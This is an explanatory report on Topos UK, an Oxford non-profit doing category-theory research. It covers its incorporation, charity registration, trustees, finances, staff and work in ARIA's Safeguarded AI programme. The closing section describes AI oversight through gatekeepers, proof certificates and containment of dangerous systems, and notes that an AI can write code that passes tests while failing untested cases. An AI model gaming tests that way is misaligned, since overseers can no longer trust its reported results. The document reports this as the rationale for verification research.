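# Topos UK: the Oxford branch of the Topos Institute and how it was set up

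## What Topos UK is and when it was founded

Topos UK, legally named Topos Research UK, is a small non-profit research organisation in Oxford, England. It uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about how things combine, to build tools for modelling complex systems. It shares a mission and a website with the Topos Institute in Berkeley, California, but Topos Institute's *Legal information* describes the two as legally independent. Some of its work is part of Safeguarded AI, a UK government-funded programme on using mathematical models and proofs to check what AI systems do.

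The Topos Institute became a legal entity in 2019 and officially opened in January 2021, during the pandemic, as Topos researcher Valeria de Paiva recalled in *Topos@4* (2025). Its chief executive, Brendan Fong, has a doctorate in computer science from Oxford and co-wrote the textbook *An Invitation to Applied Category Theory*, according to Topos Institute's *Brendan Fong*. In FreakTakes' *a category theory inspired bbn*, Fong described the institute to Eric Gilliam as an experiment in organising research for the public benefit, combining the long-term fundamental work that universities do with a start-up's focus on getting things used. Gilliam uses "BBN", after the firm Bolt, Beranek and Newman, to mean a research group that pursues its own technical vision largely through contracts. The institute produces mathematics and open-source software, including CatColab, a program in which people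 build formal models together.

Category theory studies objects, the arrows between them, and how arrows compose. For example, the objects could be train stations and the arrows journeys between them. A journey from Oxford to London and a journey from London to Paris compose to make a journey from Oxford to Paris. Composition has to follow two rules. First, staying at a station counts as a journey, and adding it to another journey changes nothing. Second, if a trip has three legs, joining the first two and then adding the third gives the same trip as joining the last two and then putting the first in front.

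Each journey can be assigned the number of hours it spends on trains. Joining journeys then corresponds to adding their hours, and staying put corresponds to zero. Category theorists call a translation like this, which respects composition, a functor. The train hours for a whole trip are easy to work out because they depend only on the hours for each leg. Total travel time is harder because it includes the wait in London, so you also need to know how the legs fit together. A method is compositional if it lets you work out facts about a whole from facts about its parts and how they are joined.

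Topos wants to do the same for scientific models, whose parts come from different disciplines and fit together less neatly. Fong gives the example of water, which an oceanographer and an atmospheric physicist both include in their models, though the physicist cares much more about vapour and cloud and much less about ice. Anyone building a climate model has to translate between the two, and often has to translate whole webs of relationships, because what matters about water in one model may be what plankton need from it. Fong hopes for a general tool, something like a spreadsheet, that would let specialists combine their models while keeping their own concepts.

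The founding date of Topos UK depends on which event one counts. Topos staff were using the name "Topos Oxford" more than two years before the UK company was formed, and the company became a registered charity eighteen months after it was formed.

### Topos Oxford, 2021 to 2024

Fong published the institute's strategic plan for 2021–2024 on 15 March 2022, after six months of interviews and redrafting, and introduced it in Topos Institute's *So, what's the plan?* (2022). The plan was to create a new mathematics of systems, turn it into public tools, and monitor the effects on society. Fong listed four equally important goals: fundamental research, societal impact, ethical action and institutional strength.

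A week later, Tim Hosgood wrote in *Brits in Berkeley* (2022) that Topos Oxford had mostly consisted of two people over the previous year, himself and Toby St Clere Smithe. Neither was in Oxford at the time, as Hosgood was working in Stockholm and St Clere Smithe was visiting Glasgow. With so few people, working remotely, it would be a stretch to call Topos Oxford a branch at this stage. Hosgood had been working with the Berkeley team since the end of 2020 and had only just met any of them in person.

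There is little record of the next two years. Hosgood's CV lists a postdoctoral post at Stockholm University until 2023 and a research visit to Okinawa that year, alongside a position as research associate at Topos. The Topos Institute blog goes back to June 2021, but no post title contains "Oxford" until March 2024, when the researcher Owen Lynch published a retrospective on an "Oxford–Topos Meeting". This evidence is thin and doesn't show what St Clere Smithe was doing, but a working office with its own staff would probably have been mentioned somewhere.

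In 2024, Hosgood became Topos's director of operations and was also an academic visitor at Oxford University. On 30 August, in Topos Institute's *Postdoc job openings in Topos Oxford, UK* (2024), Hosgood announced that an Oxford office would open in October. Hosgood had been there "setting things up for the past eight months", so the work began around New Year. Hosgood said one reason for a second office was that, with offices 8,500 kilometres apart, Topos could work with people whom distance and time zones would otherwise rule out.

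### The company, July 2024

The company was incorporated on 8 July 2024, with its registered office at 17 Beaumont Street in central Oxford, according to the *Company Overview for TOPOS RESEARCH UK (15823588)* from Companies House, the UK's official register of companies.

Topos Research UK is a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for British non-profits. Such a company has members instead of shareholders. They receive no dividends, and each guarantees a fixed sum, often £1, towards the company's debts if it closes. Topos Research UK is also exempt from putting "Limited" at the end of its name. The law allows this for charities, and for companies with purposes such as science or education whose articles (internal rules) forbid paying profits to members. So it has been a non-profit since its first year, well before it registered as a charity.

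Topos UK is a private company with no shares, registered under company number 15823588. The legal information page on Topos's website gives that number but wrongly calls the company a "registered non-profit PLC". A PLC is a public limited company, which has share capital and may offer its shares to the public. Perhaps someone abbreviated "private limited company" to "PLC".

For months after the UK company was formed, people at Topos still described the branch as being set up. On 2 September 2024 David Jaz Myers, the researcher in charge of its first project, told an online forum for category theorists that Topos "is starting a UK branch in Oxford" (Myers (2024), in *Two post-doc positions at Topos Research UK*). In August Topos had no licence to sponsor visas, so it could promise to hire only people who already had the right to work in the UK. In mid-March 2025 de Paiva reported the largest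 staff meeting yet, "as Topos Research Oxford is now a reality". Yet Gilliam's interview with Fong from the same month has a section headed "A Possible UK Expansion", and Gilliam understood that whether Topos expanded in Oxford might depend on finding the right operations manager.

### Whether a grant prompted the incorporation

The first two Oxford posts depended on a grant. In Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher in "Double Categorical Systems Theory"* (2024), Topos set the start date at 1 October 2024 "due to grant details" and said that a one-year project was funding the job. Double categorical systems theory is a mathematical framework that treats both joining systems and comparing them as kinds of composition. Topos did not name the funder there, but it is almost certainly the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), the government body behind Safeguarded AI. The successful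 applicant was to work with Myers of Topos Research UK, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists Myers as the leader of a theory project on double categorical systems theory.

The dates of Topos UK's founding and first hiring closely match ARIA's funding timetable. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI TA1.1 Theory Call for proposals* (2024), applications were open from 11 April to 28 May 2024, and applicants were due to hear the result on 10 July. The company was formed on 8 July. ARIA expected to sign grants within eight weeks of the result, by about 4 September, and Topos advertised its posts on 30 August. First-phase funding was to run until September 2025, twelve months after the start date in the advert.

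The institute, based in Berkeley, already wanted an Oxford office, and ARIA's funding rules were a good reason to form a company that summer. ARIA accepted applicants from abroad, but they had to show how their research would benefit the UK. They would count as UK applicants if they planned to set up in the UK and do most of the research there, all within the programme's duration. Applications closed almost six weeks before Topos Research UK was formed, so the company that was to receive the money could not have applied for it itself.

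Neither Topos nor ARIA gives the grant as the reason for the incorporation in any of these documents, so the link is an inference. Topos was using the name "Topos Oxford" two years before the call, and Hosgood had started setting up the Oxford office about three months before applications opened. This early start is weaker evidence against the link than it seems, because Topos had early contact with the programme's designer and could have expected the funding well before April 2024. David "davidad" Dalrymple, who conceived Safeguarded AI, had written a post with Lynch for the Topos blog in June 2023 on a research programme in "compositional world-modeling". The grant probably determined when the company was formed, though Topos would probably have wanted one sooner or later anyway.

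### The charity, January 2026

Topos Research UK adopted new articles by special resolution (a vote of at least three-quarters of the members) on 8 January 2026 (Charity Commission's *Governing document TOPOS RESEARCH UK*). The Commission registered it as charity number 1216602 on 26 January (Charity Commission's *Governance TOPOS RESEARCH UK*). The short gap suggests that the members changed the articles in order to register, though the Commission gives no reason in its entry.

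A registered charity in England and Wales is an organisation that exists only for charitable purposes that benefit the public, and that the Charity Commission has accepted onto its public register. Its trustees answer to the Commission for how they run it. The purposes of Topos Research UK are to advance education and promote research in mathematics, computer science, and science and technology studies, and to pursue any other charitable purpose the trustees choose. The list does not include AI safety by name.

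The company formed in July 2024 remained the same organisation when it registered as a charity. It is now a "charitable company", with duties to both the company and charity registers. Topos had been calling it a "charity start-up" since at least September 2025, four months before the charity registration.

The Charity Commission's *Contact information TOPOS RESEARCH UK* gives the charity's contact address as Urbanoid Workspace, Kings Meadow, on Ferry Hinksey Road, while the Companies House entry lists an address on Beaumont Street. The charity may have moved, but the addresses could also differ because a company can work somewhere other than its registered office, which is its address for official post.

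For most purposes, Topos UK was founded on 8 July 2024, when it became a legal entity that could sign a grant, employ people and owe money. Topos also gives 2024 as the UK organisation's year of incorporation. For a history of the Oxford office as a workplace, the starting point is October 2024, when the office was due to open. For donors and others concerned with charitable status, the relevant date is 26 January 2026. Topos first used Oxford as a label in 2021, but calling that the founding of Topos UK would be misleading because, by Hosgood's account, there was no office or staff there at the time.

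### Staff numbers

Topos Institute's *Director of UK Operations* (2025), dated 18 September 2025, described the UK body as a "1-year-old entity" with six staff, including research scientists, software engineers and postdocs. Topos planned to add three more people within six months. This is the clearest count of the Oxford staff. Hosgood had counted two people in March 2022.

The UK body was hiring its first senior operations employee. The job closely resembles the one Fong and Gilliam had discussed in March, so the position that the expansion was supposed to depend on was still open six months later. By then Topos could offer visa sponsorship to exceptional candidates.

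A later total is hard to find. In January 2026 Topos advertised for an engineer to lead software work in Oxford. In Topos Institute's *Principal Research Engineer [UK-2026-PRE]* (2026), it said this person would manage one or two software engineers on the UK staff and one or two outside contractors, but it gave no total for the whole organisation. In October 2026 it advertised for a two-year postdoc in Oxford, and in November for research software engineers. The Oxford staff may well have passed six by now, but adverts show only the jobs Topos wanted to fill, and some of those may be replacements.

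## Who governs and funds Topos UK, and how it relates to Berkeley

The most accurate word for Topos UK is "subsidiary", meaning a separate legal body that another organisation controls. Its company, Topos Research UK, employs the Oxford staff, signs their grant agreements and is responsible for their debts. Myers announced Topos UK in 2024 as a "branch", which suits how closely the Oxford and Berkeley teams work together. In law, however, a branch is part of a larger organisation, so the Berkeley institute would have those responsibilities if Topos UK were one.

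### Parent or affiliate

Topos has described the relationship between its UK and US bodies in different ways. Its website calls them legally independent. On 17 September 2025, Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher* (2025) called the US institute an "affiliated charity start-up". A day later, Topos's advert for a director of UK operations called the US body the "parent" and Berkeley the "head office". A parent has control, usually through the power to choose the board, whereas affiliates may share little more than their aims and a few people.

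Topos Institute's accounts support calling it the parent of Topos Research UK. Its *FY25 Financial Statements*, which cover the year to 30 September 2025, describe Topos Research UK as a "wholly-owned subsidiary" and combine the two bodies' finances. Accounts are better evidence than job adverts because auditors check them and US accounting rules set out when one non-profit must include another in its accounts. Broadly, a non-profit must do so if it is the other's only member, or if it controls most of the other's board and has a financial interest in it.

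Topos Research UK has no shares, so it can't literally be "wholly-owned". The Berkeley institute is most likely its only member, which would let it remove directors and rewrite the articles of association. The institute doesn't explain the basis of its control in the accounts.

It is unclear when that control began. Topos Institute's *FY24 Financial Statements*, signed in March 2025, say the institute established the subsidiary after 30 September 2024, although the company dates from July. The institute may have taken control later, or it may have counted from when the company started operating. The UK company had no reserves at the start of October 2024, which fits the second explanation.

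A subsidiary can be "legally independent" in the sense that Berkeley doesn't have to pay Oxford's debts unless it has agreed to. Berkeley still has power over Oxford, though charity registration limits it. The trustees of an English charity must further the charity's own purposes, even if a parent organisation chose them, so they couldn't give Oxford's money to Berkeley simply because Berkeley asked for it.

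The Oxford and Berkeley bodies have a joint strategic plan. The director of UK operations was to coordinate with Berkeley on governance, combined accounts and shared contracts. The 2025 accounts show that Berkeley transferred $96,125 to Oxford, about an eighth of the UK company's income that year.

### The trustees

Topos UK has three trustees, who are also its company directors. Ilyas Khan, the chair, and Anton De Piro D'Amico Inguanez both joined the board on 8 July 2024, the day the company was formed, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees TOPOS RESEARCH UK*. Fong, the US chief executive, joined seven months later, on 13 February 2025. Hosgood became company secretary, the officer responsible for legal records and filings, on 5 August 2024, according to Companies House.

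Khan was also the founding chair of the US institute. Fong told Gilliam that Khan had provided money, mentorship, courage and connections. Topos Institute's *FY24 Form 990*, its annual return to the US tax authorities, lists Khan as its unpaid chairman for the year to September 2024, working an average of 0.3 hours a week. Khan therefore seems to have chaired both boards for part of that summer. The US board had five voting members at the end of the year, four of them independent. Two "designators", unnamed in the return, can each elect one US director.

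The trustees also have ties to Topos's donors. Topos Institute's *Team* lists Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, and the Stanhill Foundation, a small British charity, among its major donors. Khan founded Cambridge Quantum, which merged with another business in 2021 to form Quantinuum. According to the Charity Commission's *Trustees STANHILL FOUNDATION*, Khan chairs the foundation and De Piro is one of its two other trustees. Companies House's *Company Overview for STANHILL FOUNDATION (06756042)* gives De Piro's occupation as chief of staff but doesn't name an employer.

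Topos does not publish the size or date of either donor's gifts on that page. The Stanhill Foundation held only £19,127 at the end of the year its accounts cover (Stanhill Foundation (2024)), so it is unlikely to be a large source of money in future unless it raises more.

All three UK trustees have a tie either to Berkeley's management or to a Topos donor. Founders and donors often sit on the boards of young charities, and two of the US directors, Wesley Phoa and Blake Borgeson, are also major donors. None of this suggests wrongdoing, and Topos UK has a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest. But if Oxford and Berkeley disagreed over how to divide the costs of a shared contract, Fong would have a conflict of interest, and the other two trustees, one of whom had chaired the US board, would have to decide. A trustee with no such ties would make it easier to show that Oxford's interests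 came first.

### Income and reserves

In September 2025 Topos put the UK body's revenue at £500,000 a year and projected £1 million for the 2026 financial year. The institute's later accounts cover the year to 30 September 2025 in more detail. The auditors of the group accounts relied on a separate firm's audit for the UK figures.

| Year to 30 September 2025 | Berkeley | Oxford |
|---|---:|---:|
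| Government grants and contracts | $1,183,000 | $582,000 |
| Private grants and gifts | $840,000 | $171,000 |
| Other income | $36,000 | $1,000 |
| Total income | $2,059,000 | $755,000 |
| Spending | $1,922,000 | $631,000 |
| Net assets at year end | $1,093,000 | $124,000 |

Berkeley's transfer to Oxford appears twice in these figures, as Berkeley's spending and as Oxford's income. At about $1.30 to the pound, roughly the year's average rate, Oxford's income is £580,000. Excluding the transfer, it is a little over £500,000, very close to the figure in the advert.

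Governments supplied 77% of Oxford's income, and private sources outside the group supplied about $75,000, or 10%. Oxford's net assets would have covered about ten weeks of spending at that year's rate, and its cash alone about six and a half weeks. Berkeley's unrestricted net assets, which exclude money donors reserved for particular uses, would have covered more than five months.

The UK company's own first accounts, also to 30 September 2025, were due at Companies House by 8 April 2026. Its auditors had finished by 28 May, when Berkeley's auditors signed the group accounts. The Charity Commission's *Financial history TOPOS RESEARCH UK* contained no accounts in January 2026, but they were not yet due there, because a new charity has ten months after its first financial period to provide them.

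In the September advert, Topos also mentioned two major grants, £600,000 over one year and £1.2 million over two and a quarter years, without naming the funders or giving start dates. ARIA is an obvious candidate for at least one, since Fong counts it among Topos's funders, but Topos doesn't link it to either grant in the advert or the accounts.

The larger grant is worth about £533,000 a year. If both grants ran throughout the 2026 financial year, they would bring in about £1.13 million, enough to cover the whole £1 million projection. If the one-year grant was already ending when Topos published the advert, the larger grant would cover only about half the projection. Either way, Topos UK would need new funding to stay at £1 million a year after the shorter grant ended.

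The UK company has already made the group less dependent on US federal funding. Group income rose from $1.83 million to $2.72 million in a year, and about three-quarters of the increase came from Oxford's income from outside the group. Over the same period, the share of group income from US federal agencies fell from 53% to 34%.

Some British public money probably goes directly to Berkeley. At least $260,000 of Berkeley's government income did not come from US federal agencies. UK government agencies also owed the group about $192,000 at the end of the year, nearly twice what Oxford was waiting to receive from all its grants. So the UK company's accounts alone may understate how much Topos depends on British funders.

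### Grants, contracts and gifts

Fong told FreakTakes that Topos combines research grants, contracts to solve particular problems, and gifts it can spend as it likes, rather than looking for one large donor. He said these gifts and supporters' networks were critical at the start, because it takes real resources to find out what works in a new kind of organisation. The gifts had made up about a third of Topos's funding by the time of the interview. Early major donors included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur.

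Topos's contracts usually come from relationships with programme managers at funders such as ARIA or DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. The manager gets to know Topos's work through publications and conversations, then asks for a proof of concept in an area such as epidemiology. Topos studies the problem with specialists and builds software for it on top of its own core libraries. Topos had received only ten contracts by the time Fong gave the interview.

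Gilliam asked what Fong would do with $50 million over seven years, an amount that might fund a focused research organisation, which is a temporary non-profit built around one technical goal. Fong said Topos did not yet need that much and would have preferred about $10 million, alongside continued contract work. In Fong's view, a shortage of money keeps researchers close to people with concrete problems, and an institute with too much freedom can drift into research for its own sake.

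However, contracts can commit Topos to work it would not otherwise have chosen. Fong estimated that at least half the money from the early DARPA contracts paid for work Topos would have done anyway with an unrestricted grant. He wanted that share to be as close to 100% as possible, which means finding funders whose problems already fit the research.

This model fits the group better than it fits Oxford. About a third of the group's income in 2025 came from private grants and gifts, in line with Fong's estimate for unrestricted money, although some of those gifts were restricted. Oxford had much less private money, and more than half of it came from Berkeley.

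### The search for an operations director

Topos wanted a senior operations person in Oxford whose job would include finding compatible funders. The person would also organise the technical team, work out how to fund it and deal with partners such as ARIA. They didn't need to be good at mathematics, and Fong thought it might even help if they weren't. Gilliam suggested that the expansion might depend on this hire. Fong neither confirmed nor rejected that, and described the job as a "first guess" that the right applicant would help refine.

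The expansion went ahead without a director of operations, and the post was still open in September 2025. Topos offered £70,000 to £85,000 for someone with at least five years' experience in senior operations or finance. The director would report to the UK trustees but work with Fong day to day. Topos advertised the post as permanent, but the consultancy Impact Operations listed it as fixed-term in *Director of Operations* on a university jobs site. Topos's own advert is probably more reliable.

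On 7 October, Topos Institute's *Open position* (2025) gave a closing date of 20 October, three days later than in the original advert. Hosgood, evidently its author, had spent two years setting up the Oxford office and was now partly moving to other responsibilities. Operations, finance, systems, strategy and culture now needed a dedicated senior person. Until then Hosgood had relied on three operations and administration colleagues, with outside help from Impact Ops. One of the three, Beth Williams, also keeps the US institute's books and records, so the two bodies were sharing administrative staff as well as a chief executive.

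Topos doesn't seem to have publicly announced who got the job, or whether anyone did. The Oxford branch evidently hired researchers despite the delay, but it probably relied more on Berkeley for administration than Topos had intended.

### Short posts and the plan for 2025–2028

Topos depends on a few grants, which affects researchers most directly through the length of their contracts. In September 2025 it advertised a one-year postdoctoral post at £46,275 to £50,902, with a chance of becoming a staff scientist afterwards. Someone in that post might have to start looking for another job within months of arriving, while still learning an unfamiliar branch of mathematics. Topos can't safely promise a longer contract without money for the later years, and ten weeks of reserves wouldn't pay for many extensions. A grant lasting two and a quarter years makes a two-year post much easier to offer.

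The Topos Institute's *Topos Strategic Plan*, which covers both bodies from 2025 to 2028, proposes building a fundraising team and balancing three sources of income: gifts, grants from government and industry, and earnings connected with Topos's programmes. Some of those earnings could come from software. Topos rules out two common ways of making money, advertising that targets users and business models that make it hard for them to leave. The plan sets no target for each source's share, so it will be hard to judge from the plan alone whether Oxford has diversified enough. A useful test would be whether Oxford could lose its largest grant without cutting staff.

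Topos also plans to strengthen the US and UK boards so that they form a single "cohesive, engaged, and capable governing body". Their members would oversee strategy, finance and legal matters, help with fundraising and mentor senior staff. Topos promises more outside audit and evaluation, including of its research and social impact. Closer cooperation between the boards would help with shared contracts and combined accounts. But Topos UK is a charity, and its trustees still have to make their own decisions. The closer the boards become, the more Oxford would benefit from trustees with no role in Berkeley.

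## The researchers and their links with Oxford University

Topos UK is not a department of Oxford University, and none of its known staff lists a current job there. It started a seminar with the university's computer science department in 2025, and ARIA funds projects at both organisations. Fong and Hosgood studied at the university long before the Oxford office opened.

### Who works in Oxford

Topos's two offices share a website, which makes it hard to tell who works where. Topos Institute's page *David Jaz Myers*, for instance, describes Myers as a research scientist with a PhD from Johns Hopkins University but doesn't mention an office. Other evidence places Myers in Oxford. ARIA lists Myers's project under Topos Research UK, and when Topos Institute advertised its first two Oxford postdocs, it said both would work with Myers.

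Myers wrote about categorical systems theory on the Topos blog in 2021, as a doctoral student, and later became a postdoc at New York University Abu Dhabi. The date Myers joined the Topos staff is unclear, but Topos was calling Myers "our researcher" by August 2024.

José Siqueira is a postdoc at the UK branch and works with Myers. He finished a doctorate at Cambridge in 2022 and has worked for the past couple of years on the logic of complex systems, using double categories, which have two kinds of arrow instead of one. He was at Topos UK by May 2025, so he may well have filled the post in double categorical systems theory from August 2024.

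Mitchell Riley is also a postdoc at Topos UK, according to nLab, a wiki for category theorists. He specialises in type theory, the study of formal languages in which every expression has a type, such as "number" or "proof of this statement", so that a computer can check whether expressions fit together. He previously worked at the same Abu Dhabi research centre as Myers, according to NYU Abu Dhabi's page *Mitchell Riley*, and the two wrote a paper together in 2023. In June 2026 Riley took up one of Myers's ideas in the Topos Institute's *Geometric Type Theory, Done Two Ways* (2026). That work closely matches a job Topos advertised in January, but he could have arrived earlier, because one of the 2024 jobs also involved type theory.

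Hosgood, who set up the office, is a mathematician with a doctorate from Aix-Marseille University. In the year after Topos began looking for a new operations director, Hosgood's posts on the Topos blog were mostly about mathematics and new versions of CatColab. Mathematics and CatColab were probably among the other responsibilities Hosgood was moving to.

The Oxford software team is harder to identify. In November 2026 a colleague, tslil clingman, published the call for research software engineers in Oxford. People who publish such calls at Topos tend to work in the office that is hiring, so clingman is probably on the Oxford staff and may be the principal research engineer Topos was seeking in January.

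Topos UK had six staff in September 2025, so this list of five leaves out at least one of them, and more if any of the five joined later. Some other Topos researchers work closely with Oxford but may not be based there. Sophie Libkind leads the theory part of Safeguarded AI jointly with Myers, according to *Sophie Libkind*, a profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The profile gives only "Topos Institute" as the employer. Joanna Ko, a postdoc at the institute, doesn't name an office either. Lynch was to work with one of the first Oxford postdocs, but the announcement leaves it unclear whether Lynch was also in Oxford.

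### The jobs Topos has advertised

Topos's adverts for Oxford postdocs show how its needs have changed.

| Advert | Main subject | Length | Salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Double categorical systems theory | 1 year | £46,275–50,902 |
| August 2024 | Models as structured data | 1 year | £46,275–50,902 |
| September 2025 | Double operadic theory of systems | 1 year | £46,275–50,902 |
| January 2026 | Type theory | 2 years | £47,665–52,430 |

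For the first job, Topos Institute was willing to take an expert in either systems or category theory. Systems experts could specialise in modelling or in checking that models and systems behave as they should, but they had to know some category theory and want to learn more. Category theorists had to want to work on systems. The postdoc would also write explanations that specialists in other fields could use. This makes sense for an institute that wants oceanographers and epidemiologists to use its mathematics, but it is a lot to ask of someone on a one-year contract.

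The second job had the same pay and length, and Myers described its subject as "structure-aware version control". Version control software records changes to files and merges edits from different people. Most of it compares text line by line, which can cause errors in scientific models. For example, one person might delete a variable from a climate model while another adds an equation that uses it elsewhere in the file. A line-by-line tool might merge both edits, leaving an equation that uses a missing variable. A tool that tracked the model's structure could detect the conflict. Myers wanted to use type theory for this, and published a post on the subject that November.

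A year later, Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher (UK-2025-CCMP)* (2025) was again open to either a systems expert or a category theorist. Topos now wanted the category theorist to have a background in categorical logic or in 2-category theory, which studies arrows between arrows. The salary had not changed. Topos would consider sponsoring a visa, but it wanted the postdoc in Oxford on 15 October, four weeks after the date on the advert, which must have favoured people who already lived in the UK.

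The salary was 3% higher in Topos Institute's *Postdoctoral Researcher [UK-2026-TTT]*, and the job lasted two full years from an agreed start date. Topos now wanted a more specialised researcher, who had designed new type theories and written prototype software for them. It no longer required experience of modelling systems. The postdoc would build a language in which a researcher could describe a mathematical theory and then reason inside it.

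In all four cases, Topos raised the possibility of a permanent job later. All were in-person posts in Oxford, although Topos allowed a remote start in the first and last. The benefits in the two later adverts included private health and dental insurance, a pension and 30 days of holiday plus public holidays.

The Oxford postdoc that Topos Institute advertised in October was for two years, like the longer contract in January. Topos Institute said in the advert that the principal research engineer would lead work on CatColab in particular.

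### University posts

Hosgood has had the closest formal tie to Oxford University, having taken a first-class master's degree in mathematics there in 2016. Hosgood was also an academic visitor in 2020–21 and 2024, and taught master's students during both visits. An academic visitor is normally a guest of a department, not an employee. Hosgood's *What I'm doing* describes the first visit as part of a postdoc with the physicist Artur Ekert, held jointly at Oxford and the Centre for Quantum Technologies in Singapore. The CV lists the Oxford and Singapore positions separately and gives only "academic visitor" for Oxford, which is probably more exact.

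Topos may have called its two-person British group "Topos Oxford" because the work with Topos began during Hosgood's first visit to the university.

Hosgood taught quantum information in 2024 and was writing an online textbook on the subject with Ekert and others, which would be enough to explain that year's visit. The visit took place while the office was being set up, but this doesn't mean the university was helping to create Topos UK.

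Siqueira's university posts are all in Cambridge. He is director of studies in mathematics at two colleges, Wolfson and St Edmund's, overseeing the teaching of their mathematics undergraduates. Wolfson College's *Dr José Siqueira* lists him as a Bye Fellow, a position that usually carries fewer rights and duties than a full fellowship. He also teaches undergraduates at Lucy Cavendish College and is warden of one of its student communities. In early 2026 he lectured on logic and computability for Cambridge's master's-level mathematics course. So Topos UK's best-documented academic ties are with Cambridge.

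### The TopOx seminar

Topos and Oxford's computer science department started a seminar series called TopOx in May 2025. The organisers were Siqueira for Topos UK and two computer scientists from the university, Sandra Kiefer and Sam Staton. *Inaugural TopOx seminar* (Topos Institute, 2025) describes the series as a "partnership" and says the organisers will invite distinguished speakers throughout the year to talk about category theory, logic, type theory and related subjects. A partnership to run seminars doesn't give Topos staff any status at the university or the university any say in how Topos UK is run.

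Peter Johnstone of Cambridge gave the first talk, which was open to everyone, at the university's Mathematical Institute on 13 May. He had supervised Siqueira's doctorate, so the invitation probably came through Siqueira.

Johnstone spoke about local state classifiers. A topos is a category in which one can do much of the ordinary mathematics of sets. Its "hyperconnected quotients" are smaller toposes made from some of its objects, including every part of each chosen object. The mathematician Ryuya Hora had discovered that some toposes contain a single object, the local state classifier, whose internal structure can be used to list all these quotients.

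Hora's discovery answered a question from William Lawvere, a founder of modern topos theory, for every topos that has such an object. Johnstone explained the construction, gave new examples and described attempts to settle questions that Hora had left open. This was pure mathematics, but it was related to Topos UK's work. Eight months later, Topos UK advertised for a type theorist who would also work on toposes.

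It is unclear how many TopOx talks followed. The Topos blog had no second post about the series by late November 2026, but the first post was a copy of an email announcement, so the organisers may have publicised later talks only by email.

Lynch wrote about an "Oxford–Topos Meeting" in March 2024. "Oxford" could mean the university or the city, so the name alone is weak evidence that the university took part. The notes from the meeting include LocalCharts' *Double-operadic systems theory*, about a framework that Myers was developing with Matteo Capucci, an independent researcher.

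### Category theory at the university

The computer science department was a centre of applied category theory long before Topos existed. In 2004 Samson Abramsky and Bob Coecke, who both worked there, published a way of describing quantum protocols with categories. In their approach, now called categorical quantum mechanics, the arrows of a category represent physical processes, which can happen one after the other or side by side. Researchers can draw these processes as boxes joined by wires, and prove that two protocols have the same effect by redrawing one diagram, according to fixed rules, until it matches the other.

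Topos applies a similar idea to scientific models. Fong took his doctorate in the same department, and Coecke later became chief scientist at Khan's company, Cambridge Quantum. These links make Oxford an obvious place for a British office and would help with recruitment. However, Hosgood didn't mention the university when announcing the office, so whether it influenced the decision is a guess.

Staton is the clearest current link, as both a TopOx organiser and a recipient of Safeguarded AI funding. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists Staton as the lead on "Employing Categorical Probability Towards Safe AI" at Oxford University, and Myers as the lead on a separate project at Topos Research UK. Both projects are active and belong to the theory part of the programme. Other Oxford University researchers have also had projects in the programme, including Alessandro Abate, whose project on certifying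 AI agents is active, and Nobuko Yoshida, whose project has closed.

In categorical probability, an arrow from A to B gives, for each possible value of A, the probability of each value of B. Composing it with an arrow from B to C means adding up the probabilities of all the routes through B. Suppose today's weather gives a 30% chance of rain tomorrow, and a train is late 50% of the time when it rains and 10% of the time when it doesn't. The chance of a late train tomorrow is then 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22, or 22%. The same rule works for longer chains of uncertain events.

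Staton's work complements Myers's project, which is about how systems fit together. ARIA wanted the theory teams, including Staton's and Myers's, to produce a single, dissertation-length definition of the languages that people and AI systems would use to describe the world and state safety requirements.

That shared aim doesn't seem to have led to joint papers yet. Myers, Hosgood and Siqueira list no papers with Staton or Kiefer on their websites, but the lists end in 2024 or 2025 and Siqueira's is a selection, so a recent collaboration could be missing.

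## What Topos UK does in the Safeguarded AI programme

Topos UK works on the mathematics that Safeguarded AI needs to describe complicated systems. Myers leads this research under an ARIA project called "Double Categorical Systems Theory for Safeguarded AI". The programme also supports CatColab, Topos's modelling software. In *Safeguarded AI Meeting*, the mathematician John Baez (2025) described Topos UK as "largely funded by ARIA".

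### How the programme's method works

People first write a world model, which describes the part of the world an AI system will affect, and a specification, which states what must or must not happen there. An AI then proposes a solution, such as a controller for a power grid, with a certificate showing that the solution meets the specification within the model. A small, trusted program checks the certificate, so nobody has to trust the AI. This is practical because checking a proof is usually much quicker than finding one, which can take an enormous search.

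A specification can involve probabilities, such as the limit ARIA suggests on how likely a harmful outcome is compared with doing nothing. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple argued that proofs are harder to cheat than tests. An AI can write code that passes every test but fails in cases the tests don't cover, whereas a proof has to cover all cases.

Dalrymple originally had in mind AI systems too dangerous to put on the internet, or even to let people talk to, but not too clever to contain. In remarks that Baez quotes, Dalrymple proposed using a contained system of this kind to design special-purpose agents, each with a safety guarantee for a particular use.

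### How the programme has changed

ARIA launched the programme in 2024 with three parts: tools, machine learning and applications. It hoped to show that AI could be useful under mathematical guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through a "gatekeeper" that checks what it does. It planned to give £18 million to one non-profit for the machine learning part.

In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled that part, and the £18 million went to the tools instead. AI companies' models were improving faster than Dalrymple had expected, and many of the abilities he wanted to fund seemed likely to arrive anyway. He also thought ARIA would probably not find a suitable applicant.

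ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy grids, and made cybersecurity its top priority for applications. ARIA said the pace of progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. It also judged international agreement on gatekeepers less likely. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, took over as director, and Dalrymple became a technical adviser.

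According to the thesis ARIA published in May 2026, the programme now aims to build an open-source toolkit that large numbers of AI agents can use to produce software and other designs that come with proofs. AI can now write code far faster than people can check it, and ARIA expects the same problem in science and engineering. The tools part of the programme covers theory, infrastructure, ways for people and AI to work together, and social questions such as who decides what risk is acceptable. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

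These changes favoured Topos because the tools gained money and ARIA left the existing tool contracts unchanged. ARIA lists 15 of the 22 projects in the theory strand, TA1.1, as active, including Myers's. Fewer teams than that may still be shaping the toolkit. In Azimuth's *Safeguarded AI (Part 2)* (2025), Baez reported that all but a few theory teams had been cut off from the main project and could work on whatever they liked. Baez once taught Fong and knows many of the researchers, but chose to stay out of the programme and warned that the account might contain errors.

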